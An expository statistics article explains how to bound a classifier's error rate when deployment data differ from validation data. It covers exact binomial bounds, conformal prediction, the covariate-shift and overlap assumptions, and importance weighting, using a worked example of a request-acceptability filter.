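# Bounding a classifier's error rate when deployment data differ from validation data

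## Background: what a measured error rate says, and about which data

A classifier is a program that assigns each input one label from a fixed list, such as "spam" and "not spam". Its error rate is the probability that the label is wrong. Developers can't observe this probability directly, so they estimate it through validation. They run the classifier on examples whose correct labels they already know and report the fraction it gets wrong, with a margin for chance variation.

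A classifier's error rate is always relative to some distribution of data. The source distribution, P, produced the labelled validation examples. The target distribution, Q, produces the inputs that the classifier receives in deployment. Validation measures the error rate under P, but people rely on that figure under Q. Statisticians have known since the 1930s how far to trust the figure when P and Q are the same. When they differ, its reliability depends on how they differ and how much of the difference is known.

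For example, a filter might label each incoming request to a service acceptable or unacceptable. Under P, 95% of requests are ordinary, and the filter misjudges 1% of those. The other 5% are technical, and it misjudges 10% of those. Its error rate under P is therefore 0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.0145, or 1.45%. The developer does not know any of these error rates and has to test the filter to find them.

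### Counting mistakes

Suppose the developer draws n = 2,000 requests from P, has people label them, and finds that the filter got k = 29 wrong, an error rate of 1.45%. Suppose also that 19 of these errors were among 1,900 ordinary requests and 10 were among 100 technical ones. The true rate could still be higher than 1.45%, because the sample could have contained unusually few errors by chance.

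Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, sets out the standard answer. Each request works like the toss of a biased coin that comes up "mistake" with probability equal to the true error rate, so the number of mistakes in n requests follows a binomial distribution. For any candidate error rate p one can compute the probability of seeing k mistakes or fewer. At p = 5%, 29 or fewer in 2,000 would be all but impossible; at p = 1.6% it would be unremarkable. The upper bound is the largest p at which so low a count still has probability at least δ, where δ is a failure probability that the developer picks beforehand:

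$$\bar e(k,n,\delta)=\max\Big\{p:\ \sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{n}{j}p^{j}(1-p)^{n-j}\ \ge\ \delta\Big\}.$$

The true rate can exceed this bound only if the sample contains so few mistakes that the probability of getting that many or fewer was below δ, which happens in at most a fraction δ of samples. With 29 mistakes in 2,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 1.97%, so the developer can state with 95% confidence that the filter's error rate under P is no higher than that.

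The bound is named after Clopper and Pearson, whose *The use of confidence or fiducial limits* (1934) gave limits of this type for any proportion. Statisticians call it exact because it uses the binomial distribution itself rather than a bell-curve approximation. This matters most when mistakes are rare, as they are for a good classifier. The usual textbook interval (the observed rate plus or minus about two standard errors) has zero width when the sample contains no mistakes, a fault that MIT's *Confidence Intervals for the binomial parameter p* (2015) points out. With no mistakes in 100 examples, the exact 95% bound is still just under 3%. The formula $k/n+\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/2n}$ is convenient and always conservative, but it is loose at low error rates. For the filter, it gives 4.2%, while the exact calculation gives 1.97%.

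Exact confidence intervals guarantee at least their stated coverage, but this makes them wider on average. *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) describes this trade-off and notes that some regulators insist on exact intervals anyway. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) gives the exact interval for a language model's accuracy on a test, with the same warning about width.

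The bound holds for every distribution P and every classifier, regardless of its internal workings, under only two conditions. The developer must commit to the classifier before seeing the test examples, because a filter tuned on those 2,000 requests would do better on them than on fresh ones. The examples must also be independent draws from P, which Langford calls the "only unverifiable assumption" in the theory.

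### Ranking scores

The binomial bound applies to the error rate of a fixed classifier. In conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed from the 1990s on, the user instead chooses a tolerable error rate α, and the method lets the classifier output as many labels as it needs to meet that rate. These labels form a prediction set, and the set's coverage is the probability that it contains the correct label. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2022) explains the most widely used version, split conformal prediction, for an image classifier.

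The argument assumes that the examples are exchangeable, meaning that every reordering of the sequence is equally probable. This is a weaker requirement than independent draws from one distribution. Such draws are always exchangeable, but so are the cards of a shuffled deck, even though knowing the first card changes the odds for the second.

1. The developer trains a model on separate data, freezes it, and chooses a score s(x, y): a number that is large when label y fits input x badly according to the model. One minus the probability that the model gives to y is a common choice.
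2. On n fresh labelled examples, the calibration data, the developer computes the score of each correct label. Call these scores S₁, …, Sₙ. Calibration data play the part that validation data play in the binomial bound, and they too come from P.
3. Now take the next input together with its correct label, which nobody knows yet, and call its score Sₙ₊₁. One frozen function produces all n + 1 scores, so if the n + 1 examples are exchangeable, the scores are too.
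4. Barring ties, Sₙ₊₁ is then equally likely to be the smallest of the n + 1 scores, the second smallest, and so on up to the largest. It is among the r smallest with probability r/(n + 1).
5. Let r be (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up, and let the threshold q̂ be the r-th smallest calibration score. The new score is among the r smallest of all n + 1 exactly when it is at most q̂. So Sₙ₊₁ ≤ q̂ with probability at least 1 − α, and the developer can compute q̂ without the missing label.
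6. For each new input x, the method outputs every label y with s(x, y) ≤ q̂. This set contains the correct label exactly when Sₙ₊₁ ≤ q̂.

With 500 calibration examples and α = 10%, r is 451 and the coverage is 451/501, a hair over 90%. In general, without ties, it lies between 1 − α and 1 − α + 1/(n + 1). (With fewer than nine examples r would exceed n. The threshold is then infinite and the set contains every label, which is valid and useless.)

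None of these steps depends on the quality of the model. A bad model still reaches the 90% by producing large sets. For a filter with two labels, a set containing both does not classify the request, though an operator could take it as a cue to send the request to a person.

### Average samples and the sample one has

The conformal guarantee of 90% coverage is marginal, meaning that the 90% is an average over the random draws of both the next example and the calibration sample. But a developer draws only one calibration sample and computes one threshold from it. The prediction sets built with that threshold have a fixed coverage, which may be above or below 90% depending on the sample drawn.

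Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026) show in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* that, for independent draws without ties, the coverage obtained from a given calibration sample follows a Beta distribution, centred near the target of 1 − α with variance of about α(1 − α)/(n + 2). For 500 examples and α = 10%, the standard deviation is 1.3 percentage points, so roughly one calibration sample in six gives coverage below 88.7%. Pournaderi (2026) notes in *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* that with a large calibration sample, the deployed sets fall short of the target about half the time, usually by a little.

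A training-conditional guarantee addresses this by ensuring that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration sample, the sets built from that sample have coverage of at least 1 − α. It is also called a PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee, where δ corresponds to "probably" and α to "approximately". The word "training" is slightly misleading because it refers to the calibration sample, and *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) uses "calibration-conditional" instead.

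Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, proved that split conformal prediction delivers a training-conditional guarantee if its target error rate is set somewhat below the rate to be certified. To certify 10% with δ = 0.05 and 500 examples, his simple formula requires a target of 4.5%, while his exact binomial condition allows just under 8%. The Clopper-Pearson bound is also a training-conditional guarantee, since it holds for 95% of the samples that one might draw, and Vovk remarks that his result and Langford's are nearly the same statement. Once the threshold is fixed, one can count how often the prediction set misses the correct label, and *PAC Prediction Sets Under Covariate Shift* (2021) applies the Clopper-Pearson bound directly to these errors. The marginal guarantee requires only exchangeability, but the stronger training-conditional guarantee requires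 independent draws because, as Angelopoulos and colleagues explain, the distribution of the calibration scores has to approach the true distribution as the sample grows.

Both guarantees are averages over inputs. Vovk gives the example of a predictor with a 5% error rate that is wrong for 10% of men and no women, and observes that both groups could object to the figure. The filter's 1.45% is also an average, so it can change when the mix of inputs changes.

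### When the requests change

After launch, technical requests make up 30% of the traffic. The filter is unchanged and the requests within each kind are just like those in the validation data, so its error rate on each kind is the same as before. Its overall error rate, however, is now 0.70 × 0.01 + 0.30 × 0.10 = 0.037, or 3.7%. That is two and a half times the measured rate and well above the 95% bound of 1.97%.

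The validation bound is still correct. The developer froze the filter before testing it, the 2,000 requests were independent draws from P, and the number of mistakes followed a binomial distribution. The error rate under P is 1.45%, which is below the bound of 1.97%. The error is in applying that bound to the next request in deployment, because that request is not drawn from P.

In the conformal argument the break is easier to see, because the premise has its own line. It is step 3. A deployed request is six times as likely to be technical as a calibration request was. If technical requests tend to get larger scores, the new score lands near the top of the ranking more often than its fair share, and step 4 no longer follows. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, measured the damage on 1,503 records of the noise made by NASA airfoils. They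 built 90% prediction intervals, then resampled the test records so that some inputs became more common, leaving the relation between input and outcome alone. Over 5,000 random splits the average coverage was 90.2% on the original test data and 82.2% on the resampled data. (The same authors repair the loss by weighting the scores in the ranking, provided one knows how much likelier each input has become.)

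More validation data would not have helped the filter's developer. With 20,000 requests and 290 mistakes, the exact bound tightens to about 1.6%, which is even further below the new error rate of 3.7%. The loose formula's bound of 4.2% would have covered the new rate, but only by accident. At 20,000 requests the same formula gives 2.3%, which is also too low.

If people labelled a few hundred requests from Q, the developer could run the binomial calculation on those and ignore P. But labels from deployment are often expensive or late, and sometimes impossible to obtain.

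Without them, the developer can still calculate or bound the error rate using what they know about the mix of requests. If a fraction t of deployed requests is technical, the filter's error rate is 1% + 9% × t. If the developer knows that t is 30%, the error rate is 3.7%. If they know only that t is at most 40%, the upper bound is 4.6%, and if they know nothing about t, it is 10%. These figures treat 10% as the true error rate on technical requests, but the developer estimated it from only 100 of them. Ten mistakes in 100 give an exact 95% upper bound of about 16%.

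This arithmetic is also valid only under two assumptions. The first is covariate shift, which means that the correct label for a given request follows the same rule under Q as under P. The second is overlap, which means that every kind of request found in deployment could have appeared in validation. If deployment includes a third kind of request that P never produces, the 2,000 labels contain no information about how the filter handles it, and 10% is no longer a valid bound on the error rate under Q. What must one know about Q to state a valid bound on that error rate without any labels from Q?

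## Covariate shift and overlap: the two assumptions

To see why the filter's developer needed both covariate shift and overlap, let e(x) be the probability that the classifier is wrong on input x. An error rate is an average of e(x), and P and Q differ in how much weight they give to each input:

$$\text{err}_P=\sum_x p(x)\,e(x),\qquad \text{err}_Q=\sum_x q(x)\,e(x).$$

For continuous inputs, integrals replace the sums. Labels from P are informative about e(x) wherever p(x) > 0. They can replace labels from Q if e(x) is the same function in deployment, which follows from covariate shift, and if p(x) > 0 wherever q(x) > 0, which is the overlap assumption.

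### What changes and what stays fixed

Any distribution of inputs and labels can be written as P(x, y) = P(x)P(y | x), where P(x) is the distribution of inputs and P(y | x) gives the probability of each label for a given input. Under covariate shift, Q(x) differs from P(x), but Q(y | x) = P(y | x) for every input x. "Covariate" is a statistical term for an input variable. The filter's inputs underwent this kind of shift when technical requests rose from 5% to 30% of the traffic.

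The same distribution can also be factored as P(y)P(x | y). Under label shift, P(y) changes while P(x | y) stays fixed. Suppose 2% of requests are unacceptable, and a certain phrase appears in 40% of the unacceptable requests and 1% of the acceptable ones. A request with the phrase is then unacceptable with probability 0.008/(0.008 + 0.0098), or 45%. If a wave of abuse raises the unacceptable share to 20% and P(x | y) stays fixed, that probability rises to 91%. Because P(y | x) has changed, this label shift is not a covariate shift for a classifier whose only input is whether the phrase appears.

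Under conditional shift, also known as concept drift, P(y | x) changes. For example, if the operator bans a topic that it used to permit, the correct label for requests on that topic changes, even though their wording and frequency stay the same. Comparing unlabelled requests from before and after the ban would therefore reveal no difference.

Under covariate shift, the distribution of the features changes but the probability of each label given the features stays the same. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) illustrates this with the change in people's height and weight over the last century, during which the proportion of men and women held steady. A steady proportion does not guarantee covariate shift, however. If the task were to guess a person's sex from their height, the probabilities would have changed too, because someone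 175 cm tall was more likely to be a man when fewer women reached that height.

### What counts as the input

Whether a change is a covariate shift depends on what x includes. At one extreme, x includes everything that determines the label. If raters apply a fixed written policy to the full text of a request, and that text determines the label, then P(y | x) is 0 or 1 for every text and no change in the traffic can alter it. Every change of inputs is then a covariate shift, including the wave of abuse, which was purely a label shift for a classifier whose only input was the phrase. The covariate shift assumption holds in this case but helps little, because each labelled request gives the label only for that exact text. The difficulty is then overlap, which requires the validation data to cover the texts that appear in deployment.

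At the other extreme, the developer works with a few features computed from the text. Suppose the only feature is whether a request mentions a chemical. Under P, 90% of the requests that do are homework questions and 10% are laboratory protocols. If 2% of the homework questions and 30% of the protocols are unacceptable, a request that mentions a chemical is unacceptable with probability 4.8%. If the split in deployment is half and half, that probability rises to 16%. The relationship between the feature and the label therefore changes even though the rule for labelling the full text stays the same.

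Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019), in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations*, give the general formula. For a feature z = φ(x),

$$Q(y\mid z)=\frac{\int_{\phi(x)=z}P(y\mid x)\,q(x)\,dx}{\int_{\phi(x)=z}q(x)\,dx}.$$

This is an average of P(y | x) over all inputs with feature value z, weighted by q. The corresponding average for P is weighted by p. The two agree for arbitrary P and Q only if φ is invertible, meaning that the feature determines the full input.

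An unrecorded variable can also change P(y | x). The policy might allow a question about drug doses from a pharmacist and forbid it from anyone else. If the text does not show who is asking, P(y | x) depends on the share of people sending that text who are pharmacists, which can change when the service moves from hospitals to a consumer app. The same problem could arise in an example from *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data*, where a model learns to detect COVID-19 from recorded coughs and people then use it through a phone app with their phones' own microphones. The example is meant to show a shift in the inputs alone. But if the new microphones distort the sound, two different coughs can produce the same recording on different equipment, so P(y | x) may change too.

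### Is covariate shift plausible?

In *Robust Validation*, Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020) cite the statistician Michael Jordan for the view that covariate shifts are in practice no more plausible than more general shifts, especially when there are unobserved confounders (unrecorded variables that affect the outcome). They therefore build a method that does not assume covariate shift.

There is evidence that covariate shift can fail in practice. In *Beyond Reweighting*, Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2024) used 680 studies from two projects in which many laboratories had repeated the same psychology experiments, covering 25 hypotheses at 65 sites. They predicted the result at one site (the target) from another (the source), after adjusting for recorded traits such as age, gender, education, income and political ideology. The adjusted prediction intervals fell short of their stated coverage,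 which they would have reached if covariate shift had held. Jin and colleagues also cite work on welfare-to-work experiments in which changes in the covariates explained less than 10% of the discrepancies between sites. In medicine, *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (2025) cites a study of in-hospital deaths in which several state-of-the-art corrections failed to improve predictions from one hospital to another.

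These results concern treatment effects and clinical predictions, not classifier error rates, and they do not show that violations are always large. Jin and colleagues found that, on a standardised scale, the conditional shift was often smaller than the covariate shift, so the visible change gave a rough upper bound on the invisible one. They limit this finding to settings like their own, where each laboratory tried to copy the original study and nobody was deliberately shifting the data in a particular direction. Relying on it after a deliberate change in who uses a system would be unwise.

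The best reply to the sceptics comes from cases where somebody knows how the validation examples were chosen. Suppose the developer draws them from the deployment logs and sends each request x for labelling with probability π(x), which depends on x alone. By Bayes' rule,

$$\Pr(y\mid x,\ \text{selected})=\frac{\pi(x)\,\Pr(y\mid x)}{\pi(x)}=\Pr(y\mid x).$$

The factor π(x) cancels, so covariate shift holds by construction, as Jiao, Kang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift*. This applies when a developer oversamples long requests or requests on which the filter was unsure. If the labellers skip requests they find hard to judge, the probability of selection may also depend on the label, in which case the factor doesn't cancel. The argument also doesn't cover next month's requests unless they follow the same rule as the logged ones.

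Many experiments in this field create shift by resampling inputs, as Tibshirani and colleagues did with the airfoil data. Resampling this way ensures that covariate shift holds, so these experiments test a method fairly under that assumption but provide no evidence of how often it holds in practice.

A developer also cannot settle the question with unlabelled deployment data, which reveal Q(x) but nothing about Q(y | x). *Fairness Violations and Mitigation under Covariate Shift* (2019) makes this point about most of its own assumptions and compares them to the assumption of no unmeasured confounding in causal inference. In both cases, the observations needed to test the assumption are missing, so it has to rest on background knowledge of which shifts are plausible.

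### Overlap, and what a small gap costs

Overlap means that any set of inputs with positive probability under Q also has positive probability under P. The density ratio w(x) = q(x)/p(x) is then finite for the inputs that occur under Q. Strict overlap means that w(x) never exceeds some finite number B. For the filter, w is 0.30/0.05 = 6 for technical requests and 0.70/0.95, or about 0.74, for ordinary ones, so B = 6. Under covariate shift, knowing B is enough for a crude bound, since err_Q is the average of w(x)e(x) under P and so cannot exceed B × err_P. For the filter, this bound is 6 × 1.45% = 8.7%, while the true error rate is 3.7%.

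Now suppose that 1% of deployment traffic is of a third kind, say requests in a language that never appeared in validation. The other 99% has the same mix as before, with an error rate of 3.7%. Whatever the filter does with the new language, its error rate there lies between 0 and 100%. If m is the unseen share and r the error rate on the rest,

$$(1-m)\,r\ \le\ \text{err}_Q\ \le\ (1-m)\,r+m.$$

With m = 0.01 and r = 0.037, the error rate lies between 3.66% and 4.66%. The width of this interval equals the unseen share. Both ends are possible, because the validation labels and the unlabelled traffic would be the same whether the filter handled the new language perfectly or always failed on it. Two million labels from P would estimate r more precisely but leave the width at one percentage point. An operator therefore cannot certify an error rate below 0.1% from P while 1% of the traffic is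 of an unseen kind, even if the filter makes no errors on the rest.

Johansson and colleagues prove a more general version of the upper bound, which also covers inputs that P produces only rarely. The developer picks a small cut-off ε. Each mistake counts with weight w(x) where p(x) is at least ε, and with weight 1 where p(x) is below ε. The bound then adds the amount by which q exceeds p on those rare inputs, as if the classifier got all of that excess wrong. In the three-kind example with ε = 1%, only the new language falls below the cut-off, and the bound is again 4.66%. With ε = 6%, technical requests also fall below it, and the bound rises to 26.9%. A high cut-off avoids large weights, which make an estimate unstable, but it requires assuming that the classifier is wrong on more of the traffic.

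One can narrow the interval by assuming something about how the classifier extrapolates, for example that its error rate varies smoothly from familiar inputs to unfamiliar ones. Johansson and colleagues derive such a bound too. The assumption then does the work that labels would have done, and for a new language it is hard to see what would justify it. (Theorems on missing overlap make the limit precise, and they belong with the other impossibility results.)

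### More covariates, less overlap

It is obvious which requests are new in the example, but not when there are hundreds of recorded variables. Strict overlap is then a much stronger condition than it looks. *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates* (D'Amour, Ding and colleagues, 2017) shows this for studies that compare treated with untreated patients. Its results apply to any two distributions, so P can replace the untreated group and Q the treated group.

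In a mixture of equal numbers of inputs from P and Q, a given input x has some probability of having come from Q. D'Amour and colleagues define strict overlap as the condition that this probability always lies between some η and 1 − η. Equivalently, w(x) always lies between η/(1 − η) and (1 − η)/η, so η = 0.1 corresponds to ratios between 1/9 and 9. An error rate under Q requires only the upper limit, but the two-sided condition makes the consequences easier to see.

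Overlap limits how accurately a detector can guess whether an input came from validation or deployment. If the probability never exceeds 1 − η, no detector can be right more often than that, however many variables it uses. With η = 0.1, accuracy is at most 90%. Conversely, if a detector is right 99% of the time on fresh inputs, η can be at most 0.01. A similar calculation for the same detector, using only the upper limit on w, shows that w must reach at least 50 somewhere.

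Another consequence concerns averages. Let μ_P and μ_Q be the lists of average values of the d recorded variables under P and Q. In the balanced case, D'Amour and colleagues show that

$$\|\mu_P-\mu_Q\|\ \le\ \sqrt{\lambda}\,\sqrt{\frac{1}{\eta(1-\eta)}-4},$$

where λ is the largest variance that the data have in any single direction, taken under whichever distribution makes it smaller. The proof writes the gap between two averages as the average, under P, of a variable's deviation from its mean times w(x) − 1. It then applies the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, which limits the average of a product by the typical sizes of its factors, and strict overlap limits the typical size of w(x) − 1.

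The right-hand side contains no d, so for a given λ and η the limit on the total is the same for any number of variables. If the variables are independent with standard deviation 1, then λ = 1, and for η = 0.1 the limit is 2.67. The average gap per variable can then be at most 2.67/√d, which is 0.27 standard deviations for 100 variables and 0.027 for 10,000. So with many independent variables, strict overlap implies that P and Q are almost identical in the average variable. But if the variables are strongly correlated, so that most of the variation lies along a few directions, λ grows in proportion to d and the restriction stays mild.

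The condition is demanding even in one dimension. D'Amour and colleagues note that if x is normally distributed under both P and Q, the two-sided condition holds only if P and Q are identical, because otherwise the ratio approaches infinity or zero in the tails. The one-sided version is slightly less strict, since w is at most 2 when Q has the same mean as P and half its standard deviation. But if the mean shifts at all and the spread stays the same, w is unbounded. When one variable shifts by half a standard deviation, w stays moderate for most inputs, with a median of 1.13 under Q. When each of 100 independent variables shifts by that much, the median is about 270,000.

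This puts the two assumptions in conflict. Researchers usually defend unconfoundedness, the counterpart of covariate shift in studies of treatments, by recording more about each patient, so that fewer relevant variables are missing. But the more they record, the easier it becomes to tell from the records which group a patient belongs to. The filter's developer faces the same choice over whether to include each request's date in x. Including it makes covariate shift more plausible, because correct labels may drift over time. But it also eliminates overlap, because every validation request predates launch and every deployed request follows it. Leaving the date out restores overlap but requires assuming that the date has no bearing on mistakes once the rest of the request is known.

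A common remedy is trimming, in which the analyst discards inputs where the ratio is too extreme and reports a result for the rest. However, the error rate on the remaining inputs is not the error rate under Q. Trimming can also discard nearly all the data, because the share of the mixed data that remains is at most the best detector's error rate divided by the chosen η. If the best detector is right 99% of the time and η = 0.1, at most 10% remains.

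### Text, images and lower-dimensional weighting

The many-variable problem is most severe for text and images. Johansson and colleagues give the example of a standard benchmark in which the source is MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and the target is MNIST-M, which places such digits over random colour photographs. A full-colour image has probability zero under MNIST, so overlap fails for the entire target, and the formula for the unseen share gives an interval from 0 to 100%. Yet in earlier work that they cite, classifiers trained on MNIST alone got more than 55% of MNIST-M right, and over 80% after also seeing unlabelled target images. A classifier can therefore work without overlap, but the source labels are not enough to determine its error rate on the target.

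Overlap can hold for text even though hardly any long request will ever occur twice, because it concerns probabilities and does not require repeats. If the only thing that changed at launch was the proportion of technical requests, then w is 6 for every technical request, whatever its wording. More generally, D'Amour and colleagues prove that when P and Q differ only through some summary of the input, strict overlap in the summary implies strict overlap in the full input. Other changes can still break overlap. If a new product name appears in a tenth of deployed requests and in no validation requests, overlap fails for that tenth, even if the filter ignores the name.

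It is natural, then, to look for a representation that leaves such things out. A representation, R(x), is a short list of numbers that a neural network computes from the input, and Jiao and colleagues analyse weighting in the space of these numbers. Their algorithm learns R from labelled source data, then trains a detector to tell source from target on the basis of R(x), which yields a density ratio for R(x), and finally fits a classifier with those ratios as weights. (Estimating w in many dimensions is a problem of its own, and having fewer dimensions makes it easier.)

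R must preserve everything in x that bears on the label. Formally, y and x must be independent given R(x), a property called sufficiency. Jiao and colleagues show that if R is sufficient under P, and P and Q satisfy covariate shift and strict overlap, then R is also sufficient under Q and the distribution of y given R(x) is the same under both. The chemical feature was not sufficient because homework and laboratory protocols had different rates of unacceptable requests. If the goal is only to carry over a fixed classifier's error rate, the same argument requires R to preserve only what predicts that classifier's mistakes.

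The ratio at R(x) is the average, under P, of w over all inputs that share that representation, so its largest value is never above B and is often far below it. Jiao and colleagues analyze a model in which one input variable affects the label and the others shift without affecting it. If the weights come from the raw inputs, each irrelevant variable multiplies the main term of the excess loss by 1 + τ²/3, where τ, between −1 and 1, measures how far that variable has shifted. Ten such variables with τ = 0.9 make the term about eleven times as large. Weights based only on the relevant variable avoid this increase.

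When R discards relevant information, their bound includes an extra term, the average difference under Q between the label probabilities that P and Q assign given R(x). Computing that term requires labels from Q. Johansson and colleagues have a similar term in their own bound and mark it "unobservable".

Jiao and colleagues compared their method with three stripped-down variants on six datasets and found it the most accurate on each. On a synthetic dataset called Moon it scored 91.1%, against 84.8% with the representation but no weights and 81.6% with the representation and raw-input weights, so weighting by the raw inputs was worse than not weighting. On Office-Caltech, a set of 2,533 photographs from four sources, it beat the next-best variant by less than two percentage points. When all methods started from a network pretrained on a large photograph collection, theirs came last on three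 of the four Office-Caltech targets in the main comparison. For the Amazon photographs it scored 85.9%, while training with no correction scored 95.8%. These figures measure how well a newly trained classifier performs, so they provide little evidence about whether a weighted estimate of an existing classifier's error rate would have been right.

Jiao and colleagues also assume strict overlap in the raw inputs. Their method handles ratios that are large but finite, and does not create overlap where there was none. An example from Johansson and colleagues shows why overlap in the raw inputs matters. Inputs are points in a square, and the label is 1 in the upper half and 0 in the lower half. The source data fill the upper-left and lower-right quarters, and the target data fill the other two. Let R keep only the horizontal position. R is sufficient under P, because left always means 1 and right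 always means 0. Its distribution is also identical under P and Q, so every ratio is 1 and overlap in R looks perfect. A classifier that predicts 1 on the left and 0 on the right has a weighted error rate of 0% on the source data, but is wrong on every target input. If R had kept the vertical position instead, the source results would have looked just as good and the classifier would have been right on every target input. A developer has to know something about how the labels are determined to choose between the two representations.

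## Importance weighting: estimating the new error rate from old labels

The filter's developer got from 1.45% to 3.7% by giving each kind of request its deployed share. Importance weighting generalises this to inputs that don't fall into a few obvious kinds. It reuses the labelled examples from P and counts each one w(x) times, so a mistake on an input that is six times as common in deployment counts as six mistakes. Suppose for now that the developer knows w exactly. (Estimating it from data adds errors of its own.)

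### The identity

Let Z be 1 if the classifier is wrong on an example and 0 if it is right, and let e_P(x) and e_Q(x) be the probabilities of a mistake on input x under the two distributions. Then

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{err}_Q&=\sum_x q(x)\,e_Q(x)\\
&=\sum_x q(x)\,e_P(x)&&\text{(covariate shift)}\\
&=\sum_x p(x)\,\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\,e_P(x)&&\text{(overlap)}\\
&=\mathbb{E}_P[\,w(X)\,Z\,].
\end{aligned}$$

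The second line follows from covariate shift, and the third from overlap. Kimura and Hino (2024) give the same derivation with integrals in *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning*. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) note in *Rethinking Importance Weighting for Transfer Learning* that the identity holds for any loss function, so Z could also measure how serious a mistake is.

When the overlap assumption fails, the weighted average under P omits inputs that P never produces. In the example with the unseen language, it therefore gives only the lower end of the interval, 3.66%. When covariate shift fails, the average is what the classifier's error rate under Q would be if the old relation between inputs and labels still held.

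### The estimate and its variance

Replacing the average under P with an average over the n labelled examples gives the estimate

$$\hat e_w=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}w(x_i)\,z_i .$$

The classifier made mistakes on 19 ordinary requests and 10 technical ones among the developer's 2,000. Each ordinary mistake has weight 0.737 and each technical mistake has weight 6, so the weighted total is 74 and the estimated error rate is 74/2,000, or 3.7%. The estimate is unbiased for any classifier the developer fixed before seeing the labels, because each request's weighted error has mean err_Q.

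The self-normalised version divides by the sum of the weights instead of n. Here that sum is also 2,000, so the two estimates are equal. But suppose the sample had by chance contained 120 technical requests with 12 mistakes, and 1,880 ordinary ones with 19. The plain estimate would be 4.3%. The weights would sum to 2,105, so the self-normalised estimate would be 4.1%, which partly corrects for the surplus of technical requests. Unlike the plain estimate, the self-normalised one can never exceed 100%. It is slightly biased, but *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting* (Cortes, Mansour and Mohri, 2010) proves that the two sets of weights are close with high probability in large samples if the average of w² under P is finite.

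That average, the second moment of w, also limits the variance of the plain estimate:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat e_w)=\frac{\mathbb{E}_P[w^2Z]-\text{err}_Q^2}{n},\qquad \mathbb{E}_P[w^2Z]\le\mathbb{E}_P[w^2]=1+\chi^2(Q\,\|\,P).$$

The chi-squared divergence, χ²(Q‖P), is the sum of (q(x) − p(x))²/p(x) over all inputs. It is zero when P and Q are the same. For the filter, the second moment is 0.95 × 0.737² + 0.05 × 36 = 2.32.

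The second moment can be finite even when w has no upper limit. For a normally distributed input whose mean moves by half a standard deviation, it is only 1.28. But with 100 independent inputs whose means all move by that much, the second moment is e²⁵, or about 72 billion, and no realistic number of labels would help.

Cortes and colleagues show how weighting fails in such cases. In one of their examples, P and Q are normal distributions with the same mean, but Q is ten times as wide. Few source points land far from the mean, and those few get such large weights that they dominate the result. In another, the mean of Q is so far from that of P that nearly every sample contains only negligible weights. The plain estimates of the error rate and the accuracy are then both close to zero, so a developer who looked only at the error rate would wrongly think the classifier was performing well. Checking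 the sum of the weights, which should be close to n, would reveal the problem. Self-normalising removes that warning without solving the problem, because a single example then tends to carry most of the weight.

Moderate weights can also give misleading estimates if the sample is small. With 100 labelled requests from P, there is a 61% chance that none of them is a technical request that the filter got wrong. In those samples the estimate averages about 0.7%, compared with a true rate of 3.7%. The estimate is still unbiased, because each technical mistake that does appear adds six percentage points, but in most samples it is far too low. Kouw and Loog (2018), in *Effects of sampling skewness of the importance-weighted risk estimator on model selection*, found the same pattern in simulations where the target was more spread out than the source. Of 10,000 validation sets with two examples each,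 about twice as many gave estimates below the average as above it. The imbalance had nearly disappeared with 32 examples per set, though they expect problems with more input variables to need more data.

### How many labels the weighted sample is worth

The usual summary of this loss of precision is the effective sample size, (Σwᵢ)²/Σwᵢ². In a large sample, it is close to n/E_P[w²]. For the filter, 10,000 labels would count as 10,000/2.32, or about 4,300.

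The 10,000 labels from P estimate the error rate about as precisely as 1,900 labels from Q would. A single weighted error has a variance of 0.184, which is 5.2 times the variance of an ordinary error drawn from Q, 0.037 × 0.963 = 0.0356. The standard error is therefore 0.43 percentage points, not the 0.29 that the formula implies.

The formula goes wrong because it looks only at the weights and ignores where the mistakes are. Applying the identity once more gives

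$$\mathbb{E}_P[w^2Z]=\mathbb{E}_Q[wZ]=\text{err}_Q\times(\text{average }w\text{ among deployed mistakes}).$$

When the error rate is low, this term makes up nearly all of the variance, so the effective size is roughly n divided by the average weight of a mistake in deployment. The formula instead divides n by the average weight of a request in deployment, which is 2.32. The two averages are equal if mistakes are equally likely on every input. But 81% of the filter's mistakes in deployment are on technical requests, so the average weight of a mistake is 5.0.

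The formula can also be too pessimistic. If the filter were wrong on 10% of ordinary requests and 1% of technical ones, the average weight of a mistake would be 0.95, and 10,000 labels from P would be worth about 10,500 from Q. We should expect the first case in deployment, because a classifier usually does worst on inputs that were rare in its data, and the weights of those inputs rise when they become common. The safest figure is the worst case Pournaderi identifies, n/B, which is about 1,670 here.

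### From an estimate to an upper bound

The exact binomial bound no longer applies, because a weighted mistake can count as 0.737 or 6 instead of 1. The weighted errors do lie between 0 and B, however, so Hoeffding's inequality gives a bound that holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

$$\text{err}_Q\le\hat e_w+B\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

This is the loose formula from the unweighted case with its margin multiplied by B. With 10,000 labels and δ = 0.05, the margin is 7.3 percentage points and the bound is 11.0%. The developer would do better to skip the weighting, compute the exact bound on the error rate under P, and multiply it by 6.

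Bernstein's inequality takes the variance into account. The version that Cortes and colleagues derive has a margin of

$$\frac{2B\ln(1/\delta)}{3n}+\sqrt{\frac{2\,\mathbb{E}_P[w^2]\ln(1/\delta)}{n}},$$

so B appears only in a term that shrinks quickly as n grows. This gives 7.5%. It is still loose, because it allows for the variance that the weighted errors would have if the classifier were wrong on every input.

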